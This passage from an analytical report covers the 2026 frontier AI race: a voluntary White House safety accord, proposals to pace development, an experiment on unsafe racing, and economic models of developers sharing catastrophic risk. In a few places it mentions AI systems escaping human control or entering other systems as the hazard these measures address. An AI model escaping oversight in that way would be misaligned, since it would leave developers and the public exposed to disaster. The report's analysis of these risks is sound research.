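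The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use. They check for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and prevent models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
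2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no legal obligations, though it allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

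None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop models, when it may release them or how much compute it may buy. A company could comply fully and still rush, as long as its auditors found its controls adequate. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the day he signed the pact, Trump also repeated his support for building data centres rapidly (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

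The Accord could still help a little. A board committee that lets a launch go ahead despite an auditor's warning would have to answer for a written record of that warning. This makes it harder for executives to overrule reviewers, as Google employees said executives did with Bard in 2023. The effect depends on whether the auditors can see enough and whether anyone outside the company learns what they found.

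In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic now updates Opus about that often, so the wait could noticeably slow a developer that relies on each model to build its successor. It would matter less for minor updates.

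Anthropic hopes that other companies will copy its safety practices. Amodei thinks this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, but he acknowledges in the essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He wrote that the company had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint matters because how much time pacing should provide depends on how hard safety turns out to be.

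On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity.

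OpenAI's plan and Amodei's both try to reduce commercial pressure by applying the same limit to every developer. A developer that waits alone may lose customers within weeks, but if all of them wait, customers have no better model to switch to. Waiting could even make the companies' compute easier to afford, because they could use chips meant for training to serve customers.

### Who gains from a shared limit?

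Developers would profit from an agreement to spend less, which is a reason to be suspicious of one. In Amodei's simplified example, a company spends $50 billion on training and makes a profit of $50 billion. If every developer agreed to halve its training spending and sales stayed the same, the company's profit would rise to $75 billion. The rivals in Loury's patent race would also profit from such an agreement. Competition law exists partly to prevent these agreements, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need the government's help.

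David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company shaping the rules to suit itself. Smaller developers had already complained about being left out. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in early August to discuss a voluntary framework for frontier models, but kept the framework private. Companies without access to it could not prepare for it.

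The charge is most convincing for rules whose cost doesn't depend on a company's size. If auditors and risk assessments cost $50 million a year, that would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in mid-2026, but half the revenue of a company that takes in $100 million. Lawmakers could avoid much of this disparity by applying the rules only to the most capable models, though a small company trying to reach the frontier would still face the full cost.

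A ceiling on capabilities works differently, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait while others catch up. This would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than their followers, at least until everyone reached it. It would also make the race closer, which leads competitors to take more risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model and to make more effort in Harris and Vickers's. The danger would be greatest just before the ceiling was lifted, when several developers with similar AI systems would be waiting to start again.

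## July 2026: an experiment on falling behind in a race

The effects of rivalry and financial pressure are hard to tell apart in company records, but an experiment can give everyone the same finances and change one thing at a time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on pairs of people who played rival companies and could move faster by taking risks. The experiment provides some of the most direct evidence on how people trade safety for speed, but it only weakly supports the claim in the paper's title.

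### The rules

The researchers recruited people online and matched them in pairs. Their main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately:

| Payment for the round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
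| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. A race under these rules lasts nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost kept the payments from each round and never faced a setback, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

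### A five-round race

Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and the race happens to end after five rounds. These are the players' average earnings, allowing for setbacks:

| Moves | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Both play Safe throughout | 55 | 55 |
| B plays Unsafe in the first round only, and A never does | 4.6 | 93.6 |
| B plays Unsafe in the first round only, and A in the second only | 49.3 | 49.3 |
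| Both play Unsafe throughout | 24 | 24 |

One Unsafe move puts B half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize, and adds only a 12% chance of a setback. A loses almost everything despite having done nothing risky. By playing Unsafe once, A can catch up and recover most of the loss. But if both keep playing Unsafe, they end up with less than half of what they would have earned by staying safe.

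This dilemma disappears when the maximum risk is 10%. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Unsafe earn 61.2 each on average, slightly more than the 59 they would each earn by always choosing Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that the maximum risk must be above about 13% for a pair to earn more by always choosing Safe.

### What people did

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often that person played Unsafe. Neither prediction held. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble had almost no relationship to how often they did so.

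The researchers later added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That is significantly more often than the other groups in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for things like age and nationality. (One of the paper's captions reverses the direction of this difference.) The researchers ran the three groups at different times, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so some of the difference may reflect who took part.

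After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, so some of what they found is more likely to be coincidence. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. A player who would otherwise switch half the time would switch 65% of the time.

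The copying looks weaker in the preregistered statistical model, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that model, the odds are only 1.3 times as high (p = 0.057). If there were no real effect, a pattern at least this strong would appear about 5.7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. Some of the apparent copying may therefore just reflect differences between pairs.

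The evidence about falling behind is less firm. In the fullest regression, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, with a p-value of 0.048. Leaving out what each player did in the first round raises the p-value to 0.113. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

Even the fullest regression finds this effect only after a round in which both players chose Safe. Adding up its coefficients gives the following estimates for the other cases:

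| Previous round | Odds of choosing Unsafe, for each step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 26% lower |
| Only the rival played Unsafe | 7% lower |
| Only the player played Unsafe | 19% higher |
| Both played Unsafe | 23% higher |

The last two rows cover more than half of all decisions, because people chose Unsafe more often than Safe. On these estimates, falling behind made people more likely to choose Unsafe only if they had just chosen Safe.

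The true effect of falling behind could still be stronger than this. Each extra Unsafe move adds half a step to a player's lead, so people who like to play Unsafe tend to be ahead. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalysed the data and found that winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This difference between players could hide a real fear of falling behind. An experimenter could test this by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

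### Which strategy wins

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model to explain the results. Like Han and colleagues' 2020 race model, it assumes that players tend to copy whoever earns more. Each of 100 players follows one of four strategies and occasionally switches at random. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change their moves. The other two copy the rival's previous move. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe, and Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe.

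If players strongly favour strategies that earn more, a different one dominates at each level of risk:

| Maximum risk | Dominant strategy | Predicted share of Unsafe moves | Actual share, from the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | Conditionally Antisocial Safe | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | Conditionally Safe | 2% | 56% |

At 10%, setbacks are too rare to outweigh the advantage of speed. At 60%, it is better to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival. Against a rival who always plays Safe, this player makes one Unsafe move, stays half a step ahead and earns about 103 over nine rounds. A player who always chose Unsafe would earn only 49, because its risk of a setback would be 60% instead of 7%. Always Safe never dominates, because a single Unsafe move is enough to beat it.

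At the 90% risk level, a player whose rival always plays Unsafe earns more by losing the race than by always playing Unsafe too. A Conditionally Safe player falls half a step behind this rival in the first round and stays there. It earns 16.6 over nine rounds with no risk of a setback, while two players who always choose Unsafe earn 6.8 each. This result depends on the rule that only winners suffer setbacks, whereas an AI developer that is behind can also have a serious accident.

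The predictions for 60% and 90% are far from what people did. To fit the data better, the researchers made the model's players much less responsive to earnings and more likely to switch at random. But an even mixture of the four strategies would play Unsafe about half the time at any level of risk, so a model with this much randomness would come fairly close to the data anyway. The researchers also chose the strategies after seeing how people played, so the model is a possible explanation of the results, not an independent test.

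Pham and colleagues found that AI models played the same game very differently. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. Describing a company's executive in the prompt as a risk-taker instead of as cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the results depend so much on the model and prompt, we can learn little from them about how human executives would behave.

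### Do followers give up or gamble?

Followers behaved differently in patent-race experiments. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, based their game on Fudenberg and colleagues' model and set the players' starting positions. In each period, players paid for no research, a little, or a lot. They made the most effort when tied and the least when behind. They wasted more money in races that started level.

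Other experiments found less difference between leaders and followers. When Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's model, leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) tested a longer race, and in most versions one player tended to get ahead and stay there.

These findings are compatible with followers playing Unsafe, because trying to catch up has different consequences in the two kinds of game. In a patent race, a follower has to pay for extra effort and probably gets nothing for it. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, an Unsafe move earns more right away, and a player who loses anyway never bears the risk. In the model in *Two Ways to the Top*, a firm that falls far behind makes less effort but switches to a riskier method of innovation.

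People who compete for a living may feel this temptation more strongly than the participants in an online study. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk both when the experimenters ranked them and when their pay depended on a tournament. Students responded only to the tournament.

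An AI developer that falls behind might therefore cut its research budget and still become more dangerous. In the patent-race models, a follower that slows down lets the leader slow down too, but this is less reassuring if the follower also starts skipping safety tests.

Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Silipo in which competing players could do their research together. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped as they approached the finish. AI companies may likewise find agreements to slow development easiest to keep while the most valuable systems are still far off.

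### Adding money to the race

Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could not run out of money and had no bills, lenders or investors. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. Both players also moved at the same speed, whereas a developer short of compute may fall behind however hard it tries.

Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer short of compute, as Anthropic was in the spring of 2026, might react more to a rival's carelessness than to falling behind. OpenAI's 2025 safety policy has a clause on relaxing safeguards in response to rivals, which is a milder version of the strategies that copy a rival. The players could see each other's moves, but developers often can't, so they may respond to corner-cutting they only suspect. Outside inspections could help by showing them when a rival has been careful.

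The experiment is less informative about a developer that is short of cash. An Unsafe move brought in extra money at once, as an early release might, but no player needed the money to stay in the race.

Oechssler and Schuhmacher (2001), in *The Limited Liability Effect in Experimental Duopoly Markets*, showed how to study debt in the laboratory. They assigned high or low debts to participants, who ran imaginary firms and kept only what was left after paying their lenders. Among the 48 people who competed by choosing how much to produce, those with high debts produced about 16 units on average, and those with low debts 13.5. This supports Brander and Lewis's theory that debt makes a firm more aggressive.

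Their rivals barely reacted, although the theory predicted that they would produce less. When the players could choose their own debts, 31 of the 48 chose low debt, again contrary to the theory. If AI developers behaved like this, a company's debts would affect its own decisions much more than its competitors' decisions.

A direct test of financial pressure could combine the two experiments, keeping Fernández Domingos and Han's rules and adding three more:

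1. Every player pays a bill of 1.5 units each round. A player who can't pay drops out and loses the prize.
2. Half the players, chosen at random, start with 20 units in cash. The others start with one and receive the remaining 19 after the race, so they are equally wealthy but short of cash. A setback doesn't affect this money.
3. A separate random draw gives some players a head start of one step.

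If both players choose Safe, a player who starts with one unit can pay the first two bills but not the third. Any Unsafe move earns enough to cover that round's bill. A rival who plays Unsafe worsens the shortage by cutting a Safe player's earnings from 1 to 0.6. In Bolton and Scharfstein's theory, cash-rich firms can similarly drive out competitors that depend on investors.

If players short of cash chose Unsafe more often than others in the same position in the race, financial pressure would be the cause. The random head starts would separately show how much falling behind matters. Comparing the opponents of cash-poor and cash-rich players would show whether financial pressure on one company also makes its rival less careful.

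Another version could replace the bills with a debt of 50 units, which players repay from their final earnings as far as they can. In the five-round race above, two Safe players would then keep only 5 units each instead of 55, while a player who won with one Unsafe move would still keep almost 50 on average. This would test the effect of limited liability separately from the effect of a cash shortage.

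Either version would need roughly 140 pairs in each group to reliably detect a difference as large as the one between the 10% group and the others. The original experiment had between 49 and 70 pairs in each group.

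## July to November 2026: models of firms that share a risk of disaster

An AI system that escaped human control could ruin every developer, even the careful ones, unlike a setback in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. In 2026, several economists modelled this shared hazard, in which one developer's speed puts all of them at risk of disaster. This hazard gives rivals a common reason to slow down, but each still gains by getting ahead.

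At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and asks what it would take for two such firms to stop.

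### How far two rivals would go

Their basic model has four rules:

1. Two firms develop their technology at the same speed until they decide to stop, and stopping is permanent.
2. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls as its rival's improves.
3. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can happen at any time. The risk depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
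4. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they go on earning from what they have built.

A firm deciding whether to continue compares how fast its profits would grow with how likely a disaster is. If development raises its profits at a rate of 80% a year, the firm continues when the risk of disaster is 50% a year and stops when it is 90%. The discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values money that arrives later, has no effect on this choice because the firm is weighing growth in its future profits against the risk of losing those same profits.

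In one of the paper's examples, rivalry makes firms stop later. If we measure time in years, the risk of disaster starts at 20% a year and grows by about half each year. Better technology raises profits by 30% a year, and a firm that is a year ahead gets 73% of the market. A firm whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 years, with a 44% chance of disaster by then. Two evenly matched firms also gain by taking customers from each other, which adds 50 percentage points to the rate of profit growth. They stop after 3.5 years, with a 78% chance of disaster by then.

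These two dates bound how far the leading firm goes in any equilibrium, an outcome that neither firm could improve for itself by changing only its own plan. The race ends by the later date because a firm whose rival has just stopped then would want to stop too. Each firm knows this, so it can stop and expect the other to follow.

### Seeing and trusting a rival

That reasoning requires each firm to see immediately that the other has stopped. If the news takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues to put both at risk. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

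In another example, the risk is so high that each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other did too. Stopping together is worth ten years of current profits to each firm, while racing forever is worth only 1.2 years. Because the difference is so large, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive.

Distrust is more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, and news takes two years on average. From the paper's formulas:

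| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms either stop at once or race forever |
| Above 17% | Willing firms can stop at once, and racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows |

If both firms put the chance at 50%, two willing firms would race forever at most 4% of the time. The thresholds are this low only because racing is so disastrous in the example.

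Faster news that a rival has stopped can even make firms less willing to stop. When the chance that a rival is willing to stop is just over 8%, firms can agree to stop at the same moment if the news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it arrives sooner, each firm prefers to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. Stopping becomes attractive again only when the delay is under about seven months.

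Fudenberg and Koh describe the firm that never stops as irrational, but a developer with large compute commitments might behave the same way for financial reasons. If it needs revenue from each new model to pay its suppliers, its rivals may doubt that it could afford to stop. These commitments could therefore make a race harder to end, even if the company that signed them would have been willing to stop.

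### When firms can pause and resume

AI developers can pause and start again, as OpenAI did in the autumn. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets each firm choose any speed from zero to a fixed maximum and change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and in society's preparations, rises at a steady speed below that maximum. A disaster can end both firms' profits only while at least one firm is above the threshold, so pausing doesn't remove the danger until the threshold has caught up.

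Each firm's profit is

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose racing makes a firm's profits grow by 20% a year, a racing rival reduces that growth by 10 percentage points, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep exactly to the safety threshold, which counts as pacing, their profits grow by 5% a year with no risk of disaster. Each firm gives up 5 percentage points of growth, so pacing together is better than racing together if racing carries a risk of disaster above 5% a year.

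A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, because its own contribution to growth falls from 20% to 10% and its rival's progress still hurts it. It would do this only if the risk were above 10%. With a discount rate of 15% and a fixed risk above the threshold, the outcomes are:

| Risk of disaster per year | Value if both race (years of current profit) | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
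|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing |
| 7% | 8.3 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing |

In general, if safety advances at a fraction g of the maximum speed, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. When the risk grows with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace the varying risk with a single "effective hazard" under which racing has the same value.

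Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At a risk of 7%, both would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless. Kaplan argued in February that Anthropic would help no one by stopping alone. This part of the model supports his argument only if rivals would ignore Anthropic's restraint. If they would respond to it, a leader can do better by slowing down.

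In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind always races, and the leader gives up its lead by holding back until the other firm catches up. In one of the paper's examples, a leader who holds back against a rival that never slows down is only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. But if the leader knew that its rival would never slow down, it would race to avoid even that small loss.

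Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs, because pacing then slows growth less. If safety advanced at three-quarters of the maximum speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 2.5% and 5%. In practice, firms can also spend money to speed up safety, an option this model leaves out. A developer that published its safety research might make pacing more attractive to its rivals too.

Secret progress makes pacing harder because a firm could race internally, build a lead and reveal it only when the rival could no longer respond in time. In the example, pacing can survive if models stay hidden for up to 4.7 years when the risk is 7%, but only for about one year when it is 5.5%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten the time models stay hidden. That would have mattered for unreleased models like Anthropic's Model 2.

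### How much faster a race might be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much rivalry speeds up AI development. It models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts 5% of its compute into safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe caused by any of the three destroys what all of them stand to gain.

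At full speed, developers use half their compute for capability research and the period lasts 18 months. For any other share x, the length T in months comes from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50% / x) × (2^1.5 − 1).

Halving the share to 25% gives 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months because each developer's compute doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more of it by the time it reaches the later stages. A long delay therefore requires a drastic cut in research:

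| | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Best common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most a 12-month delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule maximises the developers' total expected gains, so even this nearly complete halt to research would be in their own interest. They race because finishing earlier helps a developer win a commercial prize, such as market leadership. A one-year lead multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

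A developer that delays by one month loses 0.25% of what it stands to gain because the money arrives later, and another 2.5% because its chance of winning falls. It causes only a third of the industry's risk, so delaying alone improves the chance of survival only a third as much as a delay by all three developers would. It will therefore slow down only if a month's delay by all three would improve the chance of survival by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3% (from 50% to about 54%, for example). If a common rule made all three delay, no developer's chance of winning would change, so an improvement of 0.25% would be enough.

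The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. The share of this gap due to the contest for the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If each developer first has to count all the risk that its own research creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%.

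### If only one developer slows down

Suppose one of the three developers in Gan's model almost stops capability research, cutting it to the share of compute that would be best under a common rule. Its rivals then cut their own shares from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If the developer cuts its share only to 10%, its rivals cut theirs to 46% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%.

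One developer's restraint eases the race in this example, but small cuts may have no effect on rivals. Gan finds that rivals respond to a slight slowdown by slowing too if the prize is more than three times what each developer would receive anyway, and by speeding up if it is less. In Gan's main example the prize is exactly three times that amount, so rivals don't react. Whether real rivals would slow down or speed up therefore depends on this ratio, which nobody has measured.

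*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is more optimistic about restraint. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. If one firm can credibly commit to slower, safer development, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the university department of Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. A promise that a company can drop, like Anthropic's former promise to pause, would not have this effect.

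In their model, more competitors make the race more dangerous even if the industry's total resources stay the same, because each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off for it. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that a catastrophe shared by every competitor cancels out of each one's decision whether to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's models it doesn't cancel out, because a firm that slows down can lead its rival to slow down too.

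Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on the danger depends on the number of firms and reverses at the critical number. With few competitors, firms may put enough of the extra resources into safety to reduce the risk. Large compute budgets therefore aren't necessarily dangerous, and cutting them could increase the risk in an industry with only a handful of frontier developers.

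*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can delay a release, because firms may wait to learn from a rival's experience. Firms may also release too early to gain the advantage of being first, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. The major AI developers use broadly similar methods, so releasing too early seems the more relevant danger for them.

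### More compute for safety

Gan applies the model of prizes to the White House Accord. In the model, a developer that complies with the Accord has as much to gain from speed as before, because the Accord doesn't limit speed. A voluntary promise to go slower wouldn't hold, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

The Accord could still lead companies to do more safety work. If all three developers raised their safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though they would respond to the lower risk by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The drop to 54% is slightly larger than the drop if one developer almost stopped its capability research, so by Gan's numbers the Accord could be useful without slowing anyone down. The model doesn't estimate how much extra safety work the audits would cause.

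*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. In the model, a regulator tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible while limiting both the delay and the services that customers lose. Taking compute from capability research delays the end of that research, when its chips become available to customers. If customers could use enough of those chips, it is better to take the compute for safety research from customers now. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

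In the main example, customers should provide the compute if they would receive more than about 64% of it after the takeoff period. Giving up services worth about two months of normal use would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If research already uses more than 64% of compute, however, research should provide it instead. Gan reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so taking compute from research would be a smaller sacrifice.

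A developer would see this choice differently from a regulator, because the compute that serves customers brings in its revenue. In Amodei's simplified example, the company would lose three dollars of sales for each dollar of compute it moved from customers to safety. A company under financial pressure would probably rather take the compute from research, which would slow the development of its next model.

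### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan describes the inputs as scenario assumptions, not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers use half their compute for capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share, so the model can't show that the contest is that strong.

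Changing the assumptions can make this method fail. No strength of contest produces the 50% share in any of these cases:

- The takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, so this is quite possible.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%, though these don't assume a rapid takeoff, as the model does.
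- A 12-month pause at the start would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49%, instead of reducing it to 40% as in the main example.
- More than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful models in use, as opposed to training new ones.

These failures don't mean that developers would race more slowly. When takeoff is short and the contest has its original strength, they put 95% of their compute into capability research, the most the model allows. When the chance of catastrophe is very low, they put more than half their compute into this research even without a contest.

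The value of delay also depends on safety research progressing in the meantime. In Gan's model, if researchers learned nothing from the extra time, slowing down would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow development. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, delay still helps but rivalry matters less. The common rule then lowers the risk by 21 points instead of 69, and rivalry accounts for 44% of that reduction on average.

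### Impatience and the need for cash

None of these models includes a developer that is running out of money. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, development has no direct cost and profits are always positive. Gan leaves customer revenue out of developers' payoffs, so developers lose nothing by moving compute from customers to research. Real developers have to pay for research and lose sales when they move compute to it, which would make racing less attractive than in the models.

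*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, however, suggests how a need for cash might matter. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a lower discount rate favours pacing when risk rises as firms race further ahead of safety, because patient firms care more about the dangerous later years. A firm that needs money soon should behave as if its discount rate were high, and so be more willing to race. This is an inference, as Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss firms that are short of cash.

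The earlier example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the risk starts at zero and rises by one percentage point for each year that the firms race:

| Discount rate | Value if both pace (years of current profit) | Value if both race |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 | 8.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 4.2 |

The firms can sustain pacing at 15%, but at 30% each is better off racing. One impatient firm is enough to end the pacing, because it can secure at least 4.2 by racing, no matter what its rival does. A developer with weak finances could therefore make an entire industry less careful.

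A steady risk of bankruptcy has the same effect on a firm's plans as a higher discount rate. A firm that discounts the future at 15% and has a 15% chance of failing each year will act like one with a discount rate of 30%. Such a firm cares less about a disaster that would destroy its future profits because it may not survive to earn them. In Brander and Lewis's model, the owners of an indebted firm are similarly indifferent to outcomes in which they would already have lost everything.

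The discount rate doesn't change Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs when the risk above the safety threshold is fixed and firms can see each other's progress. But it does matter if progress is secret. In the example with a 7% risk, raising the discount rate from 15% to 30% reduces the longest delay that pacing can survive from 4.7 years to 2. Likewise, in *Racing to Ruin*, the discount rate doesn't affect the two stopping bounds, but if it doubles, news has to travel twice as fast to rule out endless racing.

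Impatience could also weaken Gan's claim that developers race mainly because they are competing for the prize. Gan assumes a discount rate of 3% a year, which is low for companies that depend on investors' money. At that rate, competition has to account for 7.5 of the 8.3 points that a developer requires before it will accept a month's delay. At 15% a year, it would have to account for only 4.5 points, and at 30%, less than one. Impatience, multiplied by each developer's neglect of the risk it creates for the others, would explain the rest.

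Even a common rule would be less cautious if it served impatient developers. If they discounted the future at 30% a year, the rule that maximised their joint gains would allow almost 3% of compute for capability research instead of 0.06%, and leave a nearly one-in-three chance of catastrophe. Regulators who wanted a safer outcome couldn't just enforce the pace the companies would agree on.

### What a model with bankruptcy would need

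A high discount rate is still an imperfect substitute for a shortage of cash. A company with a payment due next month has to find the money by then, however patient its owners are. A fuller model would keep track of each developer's cash:

change in cash = revenue + new investment − cost of current development − payments it can't cancel

It would also need to specify several things that the existing models leave out:

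1. Developers commit to compute before they know how much customers will pay, and choose how much of it they could later cancel.
2. Investors decide whether to provide more money after seeing how each developer compares with its rivals.
3. A developer that can't pay goes bankrupt, and its lenders and suppliers bear part of the loss.
4. Somebody may buy its models and data centres, so the danger and the competition needn't end with the company.

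In such a model, a shortage of cash could lead a developer to speed up or slow down. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in cash and $30 billion of annual revenue. It spends $25 billion a year on research compute and $15 billion on everything else, so it will run out of money in two years. If it can cancel half the research compute, slowing down turns its annual loss of $10 billion into a profit of $2.5 billion. If it must pay for the compute anyway, slowing down saves nothing, and the developer has to sell the spare capacity, find new investors or release something that brings in more revenue.

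## October to December 2026: Anthropic's listing and the fall in AI shares

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. These documents contain the first full public accounts of a frontier developer that isn't part of a larger company. AI shares fell sharply that autumn, but investors still valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed. The money it raised left it much better able than OpenAI to survive a few bad years.

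### What Anthropic earned and spent

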